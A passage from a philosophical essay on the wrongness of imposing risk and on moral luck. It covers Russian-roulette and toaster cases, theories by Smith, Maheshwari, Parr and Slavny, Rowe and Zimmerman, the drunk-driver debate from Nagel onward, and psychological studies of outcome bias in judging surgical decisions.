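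Thresholds also give odd results when many people share a risk. McCarthy imagines a man disposing of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his one neighbour faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream faces a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold is one in 500,000, dumping it in the pond infringes the neighbour's right, but dumping it in the river infringes nobody's. Yet dumping it in the river will harm one person on average, a thousand times as many as dumping it in the pond, and if the risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that somebody is harmed.

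McCarthy explains the difference between roulette and toast by saying that Bill intends to impose a risk, whereas the woman with the toaster merely foresees one. Smith answers with two cases. Suppose Bill's toaster is broken, and a third party offers him a slice of toast if he fires one of the 100,000 revolvers at Joe. Bill only wants breakfast and has no wish to endanger anyone, but this hardly improves what he does. In the second case, a malicious man makes toast he doesn't want, purely to expose his neighbour to the tiny risk of a fire. There is something wrong with him, but it would be impermissible to break his fingers to stop him.

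Smith proposes measuring the risk by how normal the harm would be rather than how probable it is. The less special explanation an outcome would need, the more normal it is. If Bill fires and Joe dies, the death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and could just as well have been in that one. This remains true with 100,000 revolvers, just as any particular set of winning lottery numbers is a normal result despite being very improbable. But if a neighbour dies because someone made toast, the death does need a special explanation, such as faulty wiring, a gas leak or a cook who fell asleep. Smith suggests that we have a right against acts for which our being harmed would be a fairly normal outcome. On this view, Bill infringes Joe's right however many revolvers there are, but the woman making toast does not infringe her neighbour's.

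The proposal handles these cases better than any probability threshold can, but it has problems. Suppose that high fences and trespass laws keep people away from the river, so that an injury there would need a special explanation. Dumping the chemical would then infringe no one's right, even if so many people live downstream that there is a 63% chance somebody climbs over and is harmed. Smith responds that anyone who can't accept this should give up trying to derive the answer from individual rights alone. He also has only a tentative account of why normalcy should matter. He suggests that if the fire could not have started without faulty wiring, the woman with the toaster is not fully responsible for the death, whereas Bill would be fully responsible however low the probability of death. And Smith still needs probability to explain why firing one of 100,000 revolvers may be less bad than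 firing the only one.

### "He could have killed him"

If we asked people why Bill acted wrongly, most would say that he could have killed Joe, and wouldn't mention dignity or options. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, takes this answer seriously. Maheshwari calls theories "isolationist" if they look for something wrong with risking apart from the wrongness of the thing risked, and "unificationist" if they explain the wrong of risking a killing by the wrong of killing. One reason to favour unificationism is that the wrongness of risking varies with the wrongness of the thing risked. At the same odds, it is worse to risk killing a person than to risk bruising him, and it is hard to think of a case where the wrong risked gets worse while the wrong of risking it stays the same. Maheshwari doesn't think this rules out the other explanations, since Bill's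 act could be wrong for several reasons.

Parr and Slavny had already proposed a theory of this type, which they call the Buck-Passing Account. On their view, when it is wrong to risk doing something, it is wrong because the risk-taker raises the probability of the facts that would make doing it wrong. If killing Joe would be wrong because it would violate his right to life, then firing at him is wrong because it makes that violation more probable. People who think killing is wrong for some other reason can substitute that reason.

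Maheshwari thinks the Buck-Passing Account fails for some of the things that make acts wrong. Suppose that a crueller Bill wants Joe dead, and that an intention to kill is part of what makes killing wrong. According to the account, this intention should count against the roulette because the roulette makes it more probable. But Bill already has the intention, and it counts directly against what he does. The account would fit a man who instead tosses a coin to decide whether to form the intention.

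Maheshwari also objects that to risk killing someone is simply to raise the probability of whatever makes killing wrong. Parr and Slavny are then close to saying that risking is wrong because it is risking.

Maheshwari's replacement, the Simple Account, is that risking a killing is wrong, when it is wrong, because killing is wrong. This answers Thomson. She was right that nobody can appeal to the particular fact that Bill harmed Joe, because Bill did not harm him. But it is a general fact that killing is wrong, whether or not anyone dies in a particular case. People rely on this fact in the same way when they say that attempted murder is wrong.

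Parr and Slavny can probably answer the objection about intentions. Their account refers to a whole set of facts, here that Joe dies and that his killer means to kill him. By pulling the trigger, the crueller Bill makes the whole set more probable, even though his intention is already certain. The circularity objection is harder to answer, and they concede that their account relies on a basic normative claim which they can't easily support by independent argument.

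The Simple Account has the opposite weakness. It uses the general fact that killing is wrong to explain why a risk is wrong when it is. But killing is just as wrong whether the danger comes from a toaster or from a revolver with five bullets in it, so we can't use that fact to determine which risks are wrong or how wrong they are. For that we still need to know something about the odds, as the Buck-Passing Account requires, or about normalcy.

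### If the gun was never going to fire

It may not even be true that Bill could have killed Joe. The cylinder stopped spinning before Bill pulled the trigger. Suppose the bullet had come to rest in the fourth chamber and the trigger was bound to bring up the first. The revolver was then no more dangerous to Joe than an unloaded one, and the one-in-six figure described only what Bill knew. If the world is deterministic, meaning that earlier events fix everything that happens later, the same was true before he spun the cylinder.

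Rowe's version of the roulette case involves even less danger. A woman aims a six-shooter at a man on a park bench. She has loaded one round that she reasonably believes is live, but it is a blank. Her evidence supports a one-in-six chance of killing him, but he would have been unhurt whichever chamber came up. Rowe argues that this risk exists only in her mind, and that one person's belief can't set back the interests of someone who knows nothing about it. Parr and Slavny similarly argue that neither the harm theory nor the autonomy theory can explain why pure risks are wrong in a deterministic world.

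None of this affects the evidence-relative verdict. Given Bill's evidence, he had a one-in-six chance of killing a man for no good reason, so he acted wrongly in that sense wherever the bullet was. The case is difficult for people who think that whether an act is wrong depends on the facts rather than the evidence.

They could accept that Bill did nothing wrong in the fact-relative sense and instead fault his character, because he is willing to risk a stranger's life for fun. Moore would have to go further and say that, if Bill enjoyed himself and nobody suffered, the act had better results than leaving the gun alone.

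This position is consistent, but it has awkward consequences. If Joe finds out years later, he will probably feel that Bill did something to *him*, and an objectivist has to tell him that he has only learned something unpleasant about Bill's character. If a bystander breaks Bill's arm to get the gun away from him, an objectivist, judging by the facts, has to say that she acted wrongly, though blamelessly, because she injured a man who was about to do no harm, and that Bill would have done nothing wrong by pulling the trigger.

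Bill pulled the trigger of a gun aimed at a man's head without knowing whether it would go off. That gamble is a fact about what he did, and it is an appalling way to treat anyone. But it may not make his act wrong in the fact-relative sense, which supposes an agent who knows all the relevant facts. If Bill had known that the first chamber was empty, he would have been playing a creepy but harmless prank rather than gambling.

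A more promising strategy is to count objective chances among the facts. Writers who call risk a harm mostly understand chance as a relative frequency, so that the risk to Joe is one in six because about a sixth of such shots would kill. But that frequency depends on which shots count as "such" shots. Among shots with the bullet in the fourth chamber and the first chamber coming up, none would kill.

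Rowe supports this point with an example called "Deadly Bingo". A machine tumbles twenty lottery balls and will fire a gun at a man on a bench if it draws number 13. Suppose a perfect predictor, who knows every relevant cause, sees that number 13 won't come up. A guardian who looked after the man's interests and knew this would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. Rowe concludes that the objective risk wasn't harming the man.

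Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that Rowe's case contains no objective risk. Stefánsson takes an objective chance to be the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed as possible. If a perfect predictor can be certain that number 13 won't come up, the chance of its coming up is zero, which explains why the guardian won't pay. If nobody could predict the draw, the chance is real. It depends on facts outside anyone's mind, as temperature does, and it can set back the man's interest in safety without his knowing.

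That is a good answer to Rowe, but it doesn't show that Joe was harmed. Anyone could have found the bullet by opening the revolver, so an ideal reasoner would have put Joe's chance of dying at zero. Stefánsson's account thus protects the idea that some pure risks are harms by excluding the case that made the idea attractive.

Bowen suggests a different kind of fact, about what could easily have happened. He borrows an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which one ball lies at the bottom of a hole and another is balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither falls, but the second could easily have fallen, even if nothing was going to disturb it. Perhaps people have a right that others not leave them in the second ball's position. Joe would have died if the cylinder had stopped slightly sooner or later, so on this view Bill violated Joe's right, regardless of what Bill knew.

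Much then depends on which alternatives count as close. If we hold fixed the place where the cylinder stopped, Joe was perfectly safe. The case of the woman with the blank is harder still. If she picked it by mistake from a box of live rounds, her victim could easily have died. If every round in the house was a blank, he was never near death, and she violated no right of this kind. Yet as far as she knew, she took the same gamble in both cases.

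All of this changes if the gun is truly random. Suppose Bill replaces the revolver with a device that has a one-in-six chance of firing, depending on whether a radioactive atom decays, and that the result is physically undetermined until it happens. Because there is no longer a bullet whose position could be discovered, even the best-informed reasoner would put Joe's chance of death at one in six, and his guardian would pay a great deal to have the device removed. Someone who judges by the facts before Bill acted can therefore say that Bill imposed a real danger.

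Even this doesn't settle the matter for everyone. If truths about the future also count as facts, then it was a fact that the device would stay silent, and an agent who knew this would again have had nothing to worry about. The table gives the verdicts for cases in which nobody gets hurt. Its settled-facts column includes objective chances but not Bowen's facts about what could easily have happened.

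| | Facts settled before Bill acts | All facts, including the future | Bill's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolver, with an empty chamber due to come up | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Random device that stays silent | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Fake gun that Bill reasonably takes to be real | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |

Only the middle row depends on whether the world contains real chances. It would be strange for Joe's complaint to depend on that. Suppose he thought Bill had used a revolver, then learns that it was a radioactive atom. He would hardly conclude that something far worse had happened to him. This seems to me the best reason to judge the decision by Bill's evidence. If we do, we must accept that one person can wrong another without harming him or putting him in any objective danger. Rowe accepts this, and holds that the woman with the gun wrongs the man on the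 bench even if there was no objective chance of hitting him.

### When the gun does fire

Now suppose that the loaded chamber comes up and Joe dies. Bill has done something terrible, but it isn't obvious how Joe's death affects the wrong. Bill may have committed two wrongs, by endangering Joe and by killing him, or a single wrong that is worse than if Joe had lived. Or he may have committed exactly the same wrong with a worse result.

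One objection to the view that risk is a harm is that it implies that two people with the same injury can be harmed by different amounts. Bowen imagines someone who exposes one victim to a 50% risk of electrocution and another to a 25% risk, and both get the shock. Suppose the shock does 100 units of harm, and a risk of it does harm in proportion to its probability. The first victim has then suffered 50 + 100 = 150 units and the second 25 + 100 = 125. But it would be odd to pay the first victim more compensation for the same shock because it had been more likely.

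Finkelstein and Placani reply that the final harm absorbs the harm of the risk, so both victims suffer a total harm of 100. Placani compares the risk to a seed that becomes part of the plant. Bowen objects that the shock must then have made the first victim worse off by only 50 and the second by 75, which is just as odd.

Absorption makes sense if welfare behaves like a share price. A company's shares may lose half their value on news of a lawsuit and the other half when the company loses the case. The total loss is the full value of the shares, which already includes the first drop. But if the company wins, the price recovers. If Joe's welfare worked the same way, his loss would disappear as soon as the empty chamber came up, and risk would no longer be a harm in the case the theory was meant to explain.

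Wrongs may not add up in the way that harms do. Zimmerman (2006), in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution*, discusses a case of Thomson's in which she accidentally causes her neighbour's death by turning on her stove. Thomson claimed that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove, but that she ought not to have caused the death. If she was right, causing a death can be wrong even when taking the risk of it was not. This might seem to imply that Bill, who shouldn't have taken the risk either, committed two wrongs.

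Bill's killing Joe and his endangering Joe should not count as two separate wrongs. A murderer who fires a fully loaded gun at close range also exposes his victim to a nearly 100% risk of death, but nobody charges him with a second wrong for that. Unificationists can explain this. If endangering Joe is wrong because killing is wrong, then counting both against Bill counts the same reason twice.

The remaining question is whether Bill commits a worse wrong if the revolver fires, or the same wrong with a worse result. As with the taxi, the outcome changes only the fact-relative verdict. Judged by his evidence, Bill commits the same wrong whether or not the revolver fires, and if it does, Joe's death is a dreadful consequence of that wrong. Zimmerman's view of obligation supports this second description, since Bill had the same evidence in both cases.

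Bowen's example also suggests judging a decision separately from its result. The two victims suffer equal harm, but he allows that the one who faced the higher risk may have suffered the greater wrong. Similarly, Bill makes a much worse decision if he loads five chambers and gets the empty one than if he loads one chamber and kills someone.

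## Two reckless drivers, one death: whether luck changes blame

Even if Bill commits the same wrong whether or not the revolver fires, nearly everyone would blame him more if Joe died. Philosophers usually discuss this reaction using a pair of drivers. Enoch and Marmor call them Arnold and Brian in *The Case Against Moral Luck*. Both drive home from a late party knowing they have drunk too much, and both run a red light. The road is empty for Arnold, and he gets home safely. Brian hits and kills a woman crossing the road.

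The two men are equally drunk and careless, and neither controlled whether someone would be crossing. But most courts would punish Brian much more severely, and he will probably feel remorse for years, while Arnold can promise himself never to do it again and get on with his life.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, argued that such cases expose a conflict in ordinary moral thinking. It involves three claims, which are all plausible but can't all be true:

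- We can morally judge people only for what was in their control, so we shouldn't judge two people differently if they differ only in things they didn't control.
- Arnold and Brian differ only in whether someone was crossing the road, which neither of them controlled.
- Brian is more to blame than Arnold.

Philosophers call the claim about control the control principle. If Brian really is more to blame, there is resultant moral luck, meaning that an outcome outside his control changes how we should judge him. The last claim has to be about how much blame Brian deserves. People obviously do blame him more, but they could be mistaken, so this doesn't conflict with the control principle.

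Nagel offered no solution to the problem. He thought it was too easy to drop the control principle and treat Brian as a counterexample, because the principle still seems right when we apply it to Brian. Once we notice that he and Arnold differ only in whether the road was empty, treating them so differently becomes harder to justify. But Nagel also denied that the harsher judgement is just a passing emotion, since we can predict it. If a father remembers that he has left his baby in a running bath, he knows as he runs upstairs that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned, and has merely been careless if it hasn't.

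Nagel suggested a rough formula for negligence, in which blame corresponds to the agent's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. This can't be exactly right, because it would give Arnold no blame for a drive that did no harm, and Nagel didn't believe that. But it sensibly gives no blame to a driver who isn't at fault, however terrible the accident, because that driver's fault is zero.

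### The lorry driver and agent-regret

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "moral luck" in a 1976 paper, to which Nagel was replying. Williams's best-known example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman 2014) adds that the driver was sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed when the child darted out in front of him.

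Anyone who saw the accident would be horrified, but the driver will also feel what Williams called agent-regret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), agent-regret involves the thought that it would have been much better if *he* had done otherwise, and it may lead him to offer the family compensation. His friends will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they would be disturbed if he agreed at once and never thought about the child again.

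Agent-regret reflects how people relate to what they have done, but it doesn't show that the driver did wrong. Enoch and Marmor point out that agent-regret is supposed to differ from remorse because a person can feel it while knowing that he did nothing wrong. It is hard to see how such a feeling could be evidence that he is to blame. Nagel also thought that the driver will feel terrible but has no reason to reproach himself, so he didn't count this as a case of moral luck. It would be one if the driver had neglected to have his brakes checked and this contributed to the death. He would then blame himself for killing the child, though he would have blamed himself only slightly for the neglect if no child had run out.

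(Driving down that street *was* wrong in the fact-relative sense, but we know this from the child's death, and the driver's feelings add nothing to it.)

Enoch and Marmor also suspect that agent-regret partly reflects reasonable doubts about fault, since a real driver can always wonder whether he could have braked sooner. To remove the doubt, they imagine someone who has to choose between two handles. One will save a hundred people from a disaster and the other will do nothing, and there is no way to tell which is which. The person guesses wrong and the hundred die. Enoch and Marmor think self-reproach would be irrational in this case.

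That may be true, but the case isn't very similar to the lorry driver's. The hundred people were going to die anyway, whereas the child would have lived if the driver had stayed at home. A better test would be to suppose that camera footage and an inquest clear the driver completely. Most people would still expect the death to haunt him, and it seems harsh to call him irrational for that.

The American philosopher Susan Wolf has a more generous explanation. She thinks that taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even when one isn't to blame for them, is a virtue without a name. She compares it to generosity, because it involves giving more than justice requires. On her account, a lorry driver who visits the child's parents and offers to help them acts admirably, and we can expect this of him without thinking he did anything wrong.

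### Explaining the harsher judgement away

Brian, unlike the lorry driver, was at fault. Those who think he is no more to blame than Arnold need to explain why he seems more to blame.

Enoch and Marmor begin with the thought that Brian did something worse because he killed someone, which is true in that a drunken drive that kills someone is a worse event than one that doesn't. But an earthquake that kills more people is also a worse event, and nobody is to blame for it. They add that people aren't responsible for their actions under every description. If the woman he killed had been about to invent a cure for AIDS, Brian would not be responsible for the millions of deaths she would have prevented. A defender of moral luck could reply that Brian couldn't have foreseen the lost cure but could easily have foreseen that he might kill someone. Enoch and Marmor would answer that Arnold could have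 foreseen this just as easily.

Part of the explanation may be that outcomes are evidence. We seldom know exactly how reckless a driver was, and an accident suggests that he was more reckless than average. Suppose that half of drunk drivers are slightly impaired and kill someone on one trip in 10,000, while the other half are badly impaired and kill someone on one trip in 1,000. If we know only that a drunk driver killed someone, the probability that he was badly impaired is about 91%. If we know only that he got home safely, it is still almost exactly 50%. So it would be reasonable to think worse of the driver who killed someone.

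This can't be a reason to think worse of Brian once we know that he and Arnold were equally reckless. Some of the harsher judgement seems to disappear when people know this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments in which people who compared two such cases side by side tended to blame both agents equally.

Enoch and Marmor explain much of what remains by distinguishing between how blameworthy people are and how we should react to them. Punishment, public condemnation and expressions of anger all need a justification, and blameworthiness is only part of it. For example, we shouldn't punish a guilty man if we have no evidence against him. A court may also have to consider deterrence, or who should pay for the damage. An investor who loses money on a sensible decision has done nothing blameworthy, but she still isn't entitled to get it back. Similarly, Brian may owe the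 woman's family a great deal without being more to blame than Arnold. The family's anger at Brian is understandable, and it would be cruel to tell them to be just as angry at Arnold, but it doesn't follow that Brian deserves more anger.

This account explains well how we could treat the two men differently while blaming them equally, but it doesn't show that they are equally to blame. Enoch and Marmor assume that the control principle is sound, and say they will keep it until someone finds a convincing case of two people who differ only by luck but are not equally blameworthy. People who believe in resultant luck will say that Arnold and Brian are such a case.

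Some arguments rely less on the control principle. Enoch has since compared moral judgement with judgements of rationality. When a basketball coach decides which player should take the last shot in a tied game, we can say whether she chose sensibly without knowing whether the ball went in. Since we can assess how well she used the information she had, we should be able to assess Arnold and Brian in the same way.

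Another argument concerns causation. Demirtas (2022), in *Against resultant moral luck*, asks whether causing an outcome makes a person more morally responsible, and notes philosophers' recent interest in *degrees* of causation. Matthew Talbert discusses two assassins who shoot the same victim. In one version either bullet would have killed him, and in the other it took both. Theories of causation disagree about whether each assassin contributes more to the death in the first version or the second. If contributing more to a death made someone more blameworthy, we would have to settle this dispute before deciding how much to blame the assassins. Talbert finds that implausible, and concludes that neither the contribution nor the death itself affects how blameworthy they are. One could reply that blame depends on whether a person caused a death but not on how much he contributed to it, though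 it would be odd for causation to matter in only this way.

### Responsible for more things, or more responsible

Zimmerman concedes more to common sense. He distinguishes the *scope* of a person's responsibility (what he is responsible for) from its *degree* (how responsible or blameworthy he is). Brian is responsible for a death and Arnold isn't, so luck affects the scope of their responsibility. But Zimmerman thinks they are equally blameworthy, and that the control principle applies only to degree.

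One might object that a man responsible for two thefts is usually more to blame than a man responsible for one. But the second theft required a second decision to steal, and Brian made no more bad decisions than Arnold did.

Rolffs (2023) notes in *Resultant moral luck and the scope of moral responsibility* that philosophers who reject resultant luck do so in different ways. Enoch and Marmor are more cautious than Zimmerman even about the scope of responsibility. They say that to simply assume Brian is morally responsible for a killing, and not just for drunken driving, is to assume that moral luck exists.

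Zimmerman's distinction fits what happens after the accident. Brian has to face the woman's family and explain what he did, while Arnold has nobody to face. The distinction won't satisfy people who are sure that Brian deserves more blame, but it lets them hold him responsible for the death without calling him a worse offender than Arnold.

### Accepting that outcomes change blame

The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks we should trust our harsher judgement of the driver who kills someone. We resent people more when they cause harm, and we feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. Even before we act, we feel that the consequences will matter to the moral quality of our choice. Moore thinks the best explanation of these feelings is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy.

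He also thinks the control principle gets its appeal from ambiguous words. In everyday speech, luck means something freakish. If a gunman hits the person he was aiming at, we wouldn't call the death luck, and we would say he controlled what he did, even though a gust of wind could have deflected the bullet. But the problem remains if we stop using the word "luck". Nothing Brian did put the woman on the road, and we still have to explain why her being there should count against him.

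Michael Otsuka offers a replacement for the control principle. He thinks people are blameworthy only if they had enough control to avoid blame entirely. If they did and took the risk anyway, the resulting harm can make them more blameworthy. This clears the lorry driver, who couldn't have been more careful. Brian could have called a taxi but chose to gamble with other people's lives, so according to Otsuka he has to accept that his blame will depend partly on the outcome.

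Resultant luck seems less unfair given that Brian could have avoided blame and Arnold took the same risk of killing someone. But Brian's ability to avoid blame doesn't show that the result should affect how much of it he gets. A defender of the control principle can agree that Brian gave up any claim to be blameless when he got into the car, and still say that Arnold is equally to blame.

Hartman, in *Accepting Moral Luck*, tries to explain why people are tempted to think the two drivers are equally to blame. He borrows the philosopher John Greco's distinction between a person's moral record and his moral worth. The record includes the actions and consequences for which he deserves praise or blame. His worth is how good or bad a person he is, which depends on what he would freely do in many situations as well as on what he actually does. The killing makes Brian's record worse than Arnold's,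 but it doesn't make him a worse person. Hartman thinks we notice that neither man is a worse person than the other and wrongly conclude that they deserve equal blame.

Hartman and Zimmerman agree that Brian is responsible for the death and that it doesn't reveal anything worse about him. They disagree about whether being responsible for a death makes him deserve more blame. Greco's distinction doesn't settle this, because someone who thinks blame should depend on how a person acted, and not on what followed, can accept the distinction and still blame the drivers equally.

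### From luck in outcomes to luck in everything

Nagel thought that once we start discounting luck, it is hard to stop. A man who led a quiet life in Argentina might have become a concentration camp officer if he hadn't left Germany on business in 1930. Philosophers call this circumstantial luck. Character also involves luck, because people don't choose the temperaments they start out with. And if earlier causes determine all our decisions, then even Brian's decision to drive depended on things he didn't control. Nagel feared that if we discounted all this luck, nothing would be left for us to judge.

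Some philosophers use this slide to argue that resultant luck does affect blame. Most of us think the camp officer is more to blame than the man in Argentina, even if the second man would have done the same things in the officer's place. Michael Moore argues that luck is morally relevant either everywhere or nowhere, so if it can make the officer more blameworthy, it can also make Brian more blameworthy.

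Hartman accepts the conclusion but objects that Moore's premise merely restates it. He argues instead by analogy, using three assassins who have made identical plans. Sneezy has an allergic sneezing fit and can't pull the trigger. Off-Target shoots, but a bird blocks the bullet. Bullseye shoots and kills her victim. Hartman thinks Off-Target is more to blame than Sneezy because she took the shot, even though only the sneezing fit stopped Sneezy from shooting. He argues that if luck can affect blame in this way, we have good evidence that it can make a similar difference between Off-Target and Bullseye.

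The weak point is the comparison between Sneezy and Off-Target. Sneezy accepted the job, made her preparations and fully intended to shoot. Many people would say that she is just as blameworthy as Off-Target, and if they are right, the analogy loses its premise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, luck in circumstances is more convincing when we compare the German officer with the man in Argentina. But these two differ in almost everything they thought and did, so we can learn much less from them about two assassins who both pulled the trigger, or two drivers who both ran a red light.

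Zimmerman, at the opposite extreme, tries to eliminate nearly all moral luck. In one of his examples, George shoots Henry for insulting him. Georg would have shot Henrik for the same reason, but he is deaf and never heard the insults. Zimmerman thinks the two are equally blameworthy, even though there is nothing Georg is responsible *for*. On this view, a woman who takes the last bus home is as blameworthy as Arnold if she would have driven drunk had she missed it, and all of us are to blame because of countless things we would have done in other circumstances.

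Hartman illustrates this consequence with a man called Charles, who has never gambled recklessly but would freely go to a casino and lose the family's savings if he lost his job. He keeps his job, but an angel tells his wife what he would have done, and she blames him for it. Charles would be bewildered, because he thinks gambling away one's savings is wrong and has never intended to do it. Hartman concludes that Charles isn't blameworthy, or at least not as blameworthy as a man who has actually done it.

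The most popular position lies between these extremes. It accepts that luck in circumstances and character can change blame, but denies that luck in results can. Demirtas (2025), in *Drawing a Line*, defends it on the grounds that other kinds of luck can affect what makes a person morally responsible, whereas the results of an action can't. This seems right for the two drivers. Brian's upbringing, his friends and the lack of a night bus may all have influenced his decision to drive, but the woman on the crossing had no influence on it.

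The slide is therefore not a good reason to accept all moral luck or none. But people who take the middle position can no longer use the control principle in its general form, because they accept that uncontrolled circumstances affect blame. They need a narrower principle, such as that blame depends on what people chose to do and what they knew when they chose it. They also have to decide where a choice ends and its results begin. This is hard in Sneezy's case, because she sneezed after she had made up her mind but before she could act.

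### Lucky Linda and Unlucky Ulla

The Covid-19 pandemic led to a new version of the two-drivers case. The UK restricted travel from 23 March 2020, and some people broke the rules. In *What the problem of moral luck can teach us about lockdown rule-breakers*, the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp (2020) imagines two rule-breakers who don't know they are carrying the virus. Lucky Linda drives several hundred miles to see her father in a care home. The police stop and fine her, but she infects nobody. Unlucky Ulla makes the same kind of trip and infects her father, and the infection spreads through the home and kills several people.

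Crisp thinks both women should feel guilty about putting lives at risk. Ulla can also deeply regret the deaths, but she is no guiltier than Linda. He compares her urge to atone with the feelings of someone who reverses carefully out of a neighbour's drive and kills a toddler. The eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith described such a person as feeling "piacular, though not guilty". Crisp traces the feeling to ancient ideas of ritual pollution, such as the belief that touching a corpse made a person unclean, and thinks it a poor guide to morality.

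Crisp then applies the same reasoning to circumstances. Neither woman would have made the journey if her father had lived nearby, so it seems unfair to blame either of them when other people never faced the temptation. He concludes that we should give up blame and ask what would do the most good. He suggests much higher fines to deter people from breaking the rules, and laws that take account of unusual situations like the two women's.

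Hill (2022) replies in *Pandemic Rule-Breakers, Moral Luck, and Blaming the Blameworthy* that Crisp should focus on what people control rather than what they intend. Linda and Ulla intended to visit their fathers, not to hurt anyone. If only intentions mattered, they would be no worse than "Considerate Carla", who stayed at home out of concern for others, but nearly everyone thinks they are worse. This correction matters for risk in general, because people who endanger others usually want something else, such as a thrill or a quick journey home.

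Hill also rejects the comparison with the toddler's death, because the careful driver wasn't at fault and Ulla was. He contrasts two surgeons who don't always wash their hands, one in the 1700s, when nobody understood infection, and one in 2021. Both infect patients, but only the modern surgeon has no excuse. Hill is right that we can't learn much about Ulla from people who did nothing wrong. But he acknowledges that Crisp does hold her guilty of taking the risk, so they disagree less on this point than Hill's tone suggests.

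They disagree more seriously about whether bad luck in circumstances excuses the two women. Hill allows that the distance to their fathers' homes might reduce the blame they deserve, but sees no reason why it should remove it. He adds that a fine harms the person who pays it, so if Ulla doesn't deserve the fine, making her pay it for the good of society is unfair. Crisp could answer that Linda would pay the same fine, and that both could have avoided it by staying at home. But that answer relies on the women having had a choice, which is also the usual reason for thinking they deserve blame. Tigard (2022), in *Accepting Moral Luck and Taking Responsibility in Public Health Crises*, resists Crisp's conclusion differently, arguing that such cases show how important it is for people to take responsibility for what they do.

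### Whether the harmless driver did wrong

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks Arnold's safe arrival clears him. Hartman says the driver who kills someone is *more* blameworthy than one who is merely reckless. Otsuka thinks harm can increase a person's blame only if he was already open to blame. Nagel expects a drunk driver who hurts nobody to reproach himself, though much less severely than if he had hurt someone. Even Crisp, before he gives up on blame, says Linda should feel guilty. For these writers, the dispute over resultant luck concerns how much blame Brian should get.

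But most of them are writing about blame, and G. E. Moore could blame Arnold severely while saying that he acted rightly. Therefore, someone who holds that Arnold did wrong needs a further reason, such as the argument from Jackson's case that we should judge decisions by the evidence.

Nagel himself is an exception when he discusses political decisions rather than careless drivers, because he thinks the outcome of such decisions can change the verdict from negative to positive. He says that someone who starts a violent revolution against an authoritarian regime will be responsible for much useless suffering if it fails, but "will be justified by the outcome" if it succeeds. The Decembrists, who led a revolt against the Russian tsar in 1825, would have been heroes if they had established a constitutional regime. They failed, and bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments of the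 soldiers they had persuaded to join them. Williams made a related claim about a painter who abandons his family, though he was mainly concerned with whether the decision was rational.

Nagel does set a limit, however. He thinks that even the best outcome can't redeem certain acts, because they are too terrible or too dangerous to begin with, though he doesn't explain how to identify them. Drunk driving is a strong candidate, since the best result Arnold could hope for was to get home and save the taxi fare, whereas a revolution might free a country.

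## The surgeon experiments: how outcomes sway people's judgements

Nagel thought success could justify a revolution. People also judge much smaller gambles more favourably when they pay off, and psychologists have tried to measure how much. They call it *outcome bias* when someone rates the same decision, made on the same information, as better or worse because of its result.

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports the standard experiments. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. One decision concerned a 55-year-old man who had to give up work he enjoyed because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man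 died.

The students used a scale from 3 ("clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable") to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), where 0 meant the decision and its opposite were equally good. Their instructions were to judge the quality of the thinking behind the decision.

The operation was a good bet given the odds. If the longer life expectancy applies to patients who survive surgery, the man would live an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it, and those 10 would be painful. Surgery would shorten his life on average only if the risk of death exceeded one in three. These figures are the same in the version where he dies, but the students rated the two versions differently.

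| Decision | Operation succeeded | Patient died |
|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart surgery, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver surgery, physician decides | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver surgery, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 |

Across all matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success. Each student rated both versions of every case, spaced well apart in the questionnaire, and gave them the same rating 46% of the time. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so this design probably understates the effect of outcomes.

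Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

Twenty students is a very small sample. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people. Each person read only one version and had to answer a question about the 8% risk correctly before going on. When the physician decided, the average rating was 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. When the patient decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

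Psychologists often report such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Here *d* was 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's. For the same cases in 1988, it was 0.53 and 0.21, though the change of design makes the figures hard to compare. Neither study included people who rated the decision without learning the result, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from success raising the ratings and how much from failure lowering them.

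The replication also makes it less clear that the effect is a bias. Only 44 people said that the outcome probably or definitely shouldn't count. They showed the effect too (*d* = 0.64), contrary to their stated view, but most of the others thought the outcome *should* count, so they were consistent in letting it affect their judgements. Some may have taken "the outcome" to include the risk of death, which obviously matters. Others may have been giving a fact-relative verdict. Given all the facts, an operation that kills the patient was the wrong choice, and one point on the scale, "incorrect, but not unreasonable", fits that verdict.

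### When a result is fair evidence

People who judge by results have a better defence than that, because a result can be evidence of how careless someone was, as with the two drunk drivers. Baron and Hershey accept this. If all we know about a decision is that a space shuttle blew up afterwards, we can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly. Likewise, someone who hears that a surgeon's patient died may wonder whether the surgeon missed a warning sign.

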